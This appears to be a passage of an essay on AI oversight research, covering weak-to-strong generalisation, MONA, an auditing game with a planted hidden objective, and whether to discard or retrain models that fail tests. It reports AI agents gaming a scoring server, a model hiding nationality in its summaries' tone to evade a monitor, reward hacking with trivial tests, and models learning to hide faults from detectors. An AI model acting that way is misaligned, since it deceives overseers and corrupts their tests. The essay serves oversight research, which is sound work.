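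The researchers counted how often students agreed with their supervisors, to find out whether the students had learned the task or the supervisors' mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is right on 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A student that only copied would repeat all 300 mistakes, while one that ignored the supervisor and was right 90% of the time would repeat about 30. The real students fell in between. In many cases they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have learned some of the mistakes. But larger students repeated fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to memorise them.

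Longer training made students copy more. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the training data once. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 points of the gap. A developer needs correct answers to find that moment, and a project that depends on raters doesn't have them.

Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers:

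loss = (1 − α) · CE(student, supervisor's label) + α · CE(student, student's own answer)

CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student gives the target answer less probability, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the supervisor labels a program "broken" and the student predicts "works". The loss is lowest when the student gives "works" a probability of α. With α = 0.75 the student still favours "works", and with α = 0 training pushes it towards "broken". On the language questions, this change raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. When the two models were close in ability, it made little difference or did harm. It can also reinforce the student's own mistakes. Burns and colleagues found no method that worked in all three settings.

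### Where the students' advantage comes from, and where it disappears

A student model can outperform its teacher partly because the two have learned different things. In an example from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), a student that is 60% accurate learns from a teacher that is 70% accurate and ends up at 75%. The teacher has learned from correct answers and the student has different knowledge from its own pre-training, so each can correct some of the other's errors. The gain should therefore be smaller when the two models have similar blind spots. Theorists have also attributed the gain to the student's greater capacity, differences in how developers constrain the two models during training, and early stopping, according to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*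 (2025) also supports early stopping. It concludes from theory and experiments that the student should not be trained too much, and that the teacher must be reasonably accurate and its confidence must reflect how likely it is to be right.

Students can lose their advantage when the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied data in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the right answer. For example, photographs of cows usually show pasture and photographs of camels usually show desert. They proved for a simplified model that, given enough examples, the student always outperforms its supervisor if exceptions, such as cows in a desert, are equally common in the supervisor's data and the student's. Otherwise, the student may not improve on the supervisor however much data it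 gets. Their experiments matched these results, and retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about recovered much of the loss.

Raters face the same mismatch when they learn to judge on easy examples and then rate hard ones. *Trust Functions* (2026) reviews earlier work in which confidently wrong labels could destabilise a student model's training when the new examples differed from the old. It also notes that in earlier studies, students of weak supervisors still performed worse than models trained on correct answers.

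In 2024, *Super(ficial)-alignment* raised the more worrying possibility that a student might behave well on everything its supervisor understands and badly elsewhere. Its example is a strong model that behaves badly on a question about a drug its supervisor doesn't know. More recent tests show how a student could go wrong in such cases without intending to deceive. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no human labels, and methods that train on easy labelled questions in the hope that the ability carries over to hard ones. They gave a Llama model pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added an irrelevant feature to one solution chosen at random. In one version a character agreed with that solution, and in another the solution had extra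 punctuation.

The methods did worse when the added feature was prominent. Most of them sorted politicians' statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked which were factually correct. No method was reliable, and combining several helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues also found problems when nearly all the training examples were sound, as they would be in a search for rare malicious code, and when some questions had no definite answer.

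### A large gain that did not carry over

The largest reported success came from AI agents that did the research themselves. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two people spent seven days adjusting earlier methods on a set of chat preferences, with small open models as teacher and student, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings. Their best method recovered 97%.

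Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that when the team applied that method to other tasks, it recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, where the human-tuned methods had recovered half as much. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by half a percentage point, which was within the noise.

The 97% also depends more on the right answers than it seems to. The agents never saw the answers, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and keep whatever scored best. Some tried to exploit the scoring, for instance by repeating the work with different random seeds and picking a lucky one. On the mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, without using the teacher. On code, another ran the programs and read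 off the results. The team caught and disqualified these entries. A project without hidden answers would have had no scores for catching such entries or choosing the good methods.

### Better ratings or better generalisation

The case for relying on generalisation is strongest where people judge poorly and the model already knows the answer. In one experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five annotators were an estimated 60% accurate on a task where pre-trained models were far better than people. A method that used no human labels reached 80%, matching training on correct answers. Training on the annotators' labels would have made the model worse at the task. Critics and debates would have improved those labels only as far as people could follow the arguments, a limit generalisation doesn't have. Generalisation also takes no rater time, and it may improve as models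 grow, since larger students have been found to copy fewer mistakes.

The same researchers showed the method's limit with a task they designed to be impossible for it. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method failed because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. A developer who wants something the model wouldn't infer on its own has to specify it through feedback.

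Google DeepMind prefers to improve the feedback and has chosen to focus on debate, because it thinks nobody understands well enough how to change a training set-up so that models are sure to generalise as intended from flawed ratings. Debate at least has an argument for why honesty should win, and researchers can test the steps of that argument. A developer who relies on generalisation without a theory or correct answers might not know when it had failed.

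The disagreement is about which of the ideas that fit the ratings is most prominent in the model. If "this program works" is more prominent than "a rater would think this program works", flawed ratings may be good enough. Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may be too easy in this respect. The student models had probably not learned to predict a small model's mistakes, but a future model will have learned a great deal about people's mistakes. The student models had also read human-level answers in pre-training, whereas a superhuman model would have to find answers that no text contains.

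Better ratings contain fewer errors for generalisation to correct, so a project can work on both. A project that trains on comparisons should probably spend its money on the ratings first, because student models recovered only about 10% of the performance gap on preference data.

### Rewarding the steps

A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding a language model for correct final answers to school mathematics problems (outcome-based feedback) with rewarding it for steps that look sound (process-based feedback). Both methods produced about the same share of correct answers, and outcome-based feedback needed fewer human labels. But many solutions with correct answers contained a faulty step, and fixing this required either human judgements of the steps or a reward model that imitated those judgements.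 Compared with the previous best results, the best systems reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%, and the share of wrong final answers from 16.8% to 12.7%.

Judging each step doesn't solve the problem if training also rewards a step for what it makes possible later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, show how an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one. A Gemini model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program that has to pass them. It earns a reward for tests that are valid and correct, but nobody scores whether they cover the difficult cases. Some invented rewards show the incentive:

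| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reward for a program scored on those tests | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the immediate reward plus all expected later rewards, so it favours trivial tests. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, chooses the action that maximises

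r + A

where r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how useful the action will be later. The later reward itself never flows back. In the table, both kinds of test now earn 0.9, and an overseer who values thoroughness can tip the balance through A. The model can still pursue long plans, but only plans that look good to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues used the same ratings for ordinary training and MONA. The model given ordinary training learned to write trivial tests, so it earned more reward than the model trained with MONA but wrote worse programs, as measured by hidden tests.

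In another experiment, the model had to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. It first rewrote each application, with a monitor penalising any mention of nationality, and then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the right decision matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor flagged almost nothing. The model was conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's debt-to-income ratio as very low, but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had very little disposable income.

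The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality on each application. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score stayed the same. This test, which works like reversing a user's opinion, revealed what the monitor had missed. The monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the model to hide its use of nationality, because the model still hid it in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality. The model may have already tended to avoid the subject.

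MONA has several costs:

- It gives up good strategies that people don't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging in advance would have marked it down.
- It does nothing about cheating within a single step. The model could still write a program that stores the expected test results, and a rater who misses this will reward it.
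- The overseer's approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. When the researchers based it on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the loan model learned to pass nationality to the copy.
- It removes the reward for long-term trickery but cannot guarantee that a model has no such habits from elsewhere.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough. They developed it for models whose plans people can no longer follow. Step size matters in the meantime, because each step should be the largest piece of work that raters can judge accurately.

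### An audit of a planted objective

All of these tests start from a suspicion about a particular fault. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden aim without knowing beforehand what it was. The team trained a language model to do whatever reward models score highly, even things no user would want. They gave it documents describing dozens of invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of them.

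The model also exploited flaws that it had only read about and never practised exploiting. A list of separate learned habits would not explain this. This simple two-explanation test suggests that the model had acquired the general aim of pleasing reward models.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using a mixture of unusual prompts, searches of the training data and analysis of the model's internals. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed. This suggests that developers, who have access to the model and its training data, could find such an objective, but customers and outside testers without that access may not. But four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and the teams knew they were playing an auditing game. They could also search the training data for the documents used to plant the objective. There would be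 no such documents to find if a model had picked up an aim from thousands of slightly mistaken ratings.

### Discarding a model that fails, or training it until it passes

When a model fails a test, a developer can throw it away or train it to pass. Suppose a training method produces 1,000 models, 100 of them bad. A test catches 80 of the bad ones and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 good ones, a false-alarm rate of 5%.

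If the developer discards every model that fails, 875 remain. Twenty of these are bad, or 2.3%. If the developer instead retrains the failures until they pass, all 1,000 remain. Suppose that retraining cures half of the 80 bad models and teaches the other half to hide the fault from the test. With the 20 that the test missed, 60 bad models are now in use:

| What happens to failures | Models in use | Bad ones among them |
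|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 10% |
| The developer discards them | 875 | 2.3% |
| The developer retrains them until they pass | 1,000 | 6% |

Retraining works as well as discarding only if fewer than about 3 of the 80 models learn to hide the behaviour. Experiments have shown that training a model against a detector can teach it to hide the behaviour while continuing it. Retraining also makes the test uninformative, because good and bad models now all pass.

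Selecting models by testing them works less well when the training method produces mostly bad ones. If 900 of 1,000 models are bad, and the test passes 180 of them along with 95 of the 100 good ones, about 65% of the models that pass are bad. A developer whose models keep failing should therefore look for the fault in the training method. Fixing a cause, such as a programming task that rewards cheating, is safer than penalising the model for the test result. But a developer who adjusts the method after every failure until a model passes is slowly training against the test. Using one set of tests during development and another for the final decision limits this.

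Discarding a model is hardest when it is finished and customers are waiting for it. Suppose a company has announced a release date for a new agent, and internal tests then show that the agent sometimes acts beyond its permissions. If the company holds the model back, it accepts the delay that comes with selection, and the tests remain useful for the next model. If the company instead trains the model on those tests until the model passes and then releases it, the decision moves from the second row of the table to the third.

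### Doubts about how feedback generalises

In March 2021, several researchers argued about this choice in comments on a draft of Cotra's essay. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, suggested that if the people giving feedback could see how a model reasons, they could select models that get the right answer for the right reason. Cotra was wary of this and wanted to keep the tools for inspecting models out of training, so that models would not learn to look good when inspected.

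Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, thought the danger was manageable. He argued that training is a simple process that adjusts parameters a little at a time, and that a good overseer can mostly avoid being tricked by it. But if the model itself is trying to deceive the overseer, Hubinger thought, the developer has already lost. He wanted to use the tools early, to keep training from producing such a model. His distinction is reasonable, but a developer can't easily tell from a clean test result whether the model is trying to deceive the overseer, so Cotra's caution is the better rule for any test that decides a release.

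Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the same institute, raised the more basic objection that although GPT-3 evidently contained medical knowledge, nobody knew where it was or how to make the model apply it. He had more hope for studying the inside of the model than for training it with ratings. Cotra rewrote her description of the problem to emphasize human feedback less and to ask how anybody could verify that a model was performing as well as it could.

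He also doubted that perfect feedback would be enough. In Go, nobody can corrupt the feedback signal, but hard enough optimisation might still produce a system that plays well in order to pursue aims of its own. Cotra added to her draft that such problems might appear at a certain scale.

Cotra and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely this was. Cotra had described the pessimists as assuming that models generalise in the worst possible way. Yudkowsky replied that this fairly described the whole history of machine learning, if generalising means learning the concept a person would have learned. Cotra answered that it was still a worst-case assumption, even if the worst case was probable. Many researchers she knew thought it improbable and pointed to networks that generalise much as people do. She didn't find their arguments very convincing, but she remained uncertain.

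Later experiments partly support both sides. Larger student models repeat fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which is the human-like generalisation the optimists had in mind. But the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested often followed the most prominent feature in the data when it was the wrong one, even without any training pressure to deceive.

Hubinger also doubted the choice of projects. He thought much of the work on a medical adviser would be engineering specific to medicine, and that researchers would learn more by working directly on getting a model to tell people everything it knows. Cotra replied that the model has to add to what people already know, or a project on honesty might do little more than correct errors people can spot for themselves. Hubinger said he hadn't considered this and became more favourable to her proposal.

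Yudkowsky saw some promise in sandwiching, as long as the researchers don't try too many times and the system isn't too capable. Each new attempt raises the chance that they find a method that also fools the expert graders, and a sufficiently capable system might anticipate the graders and behave well for them.
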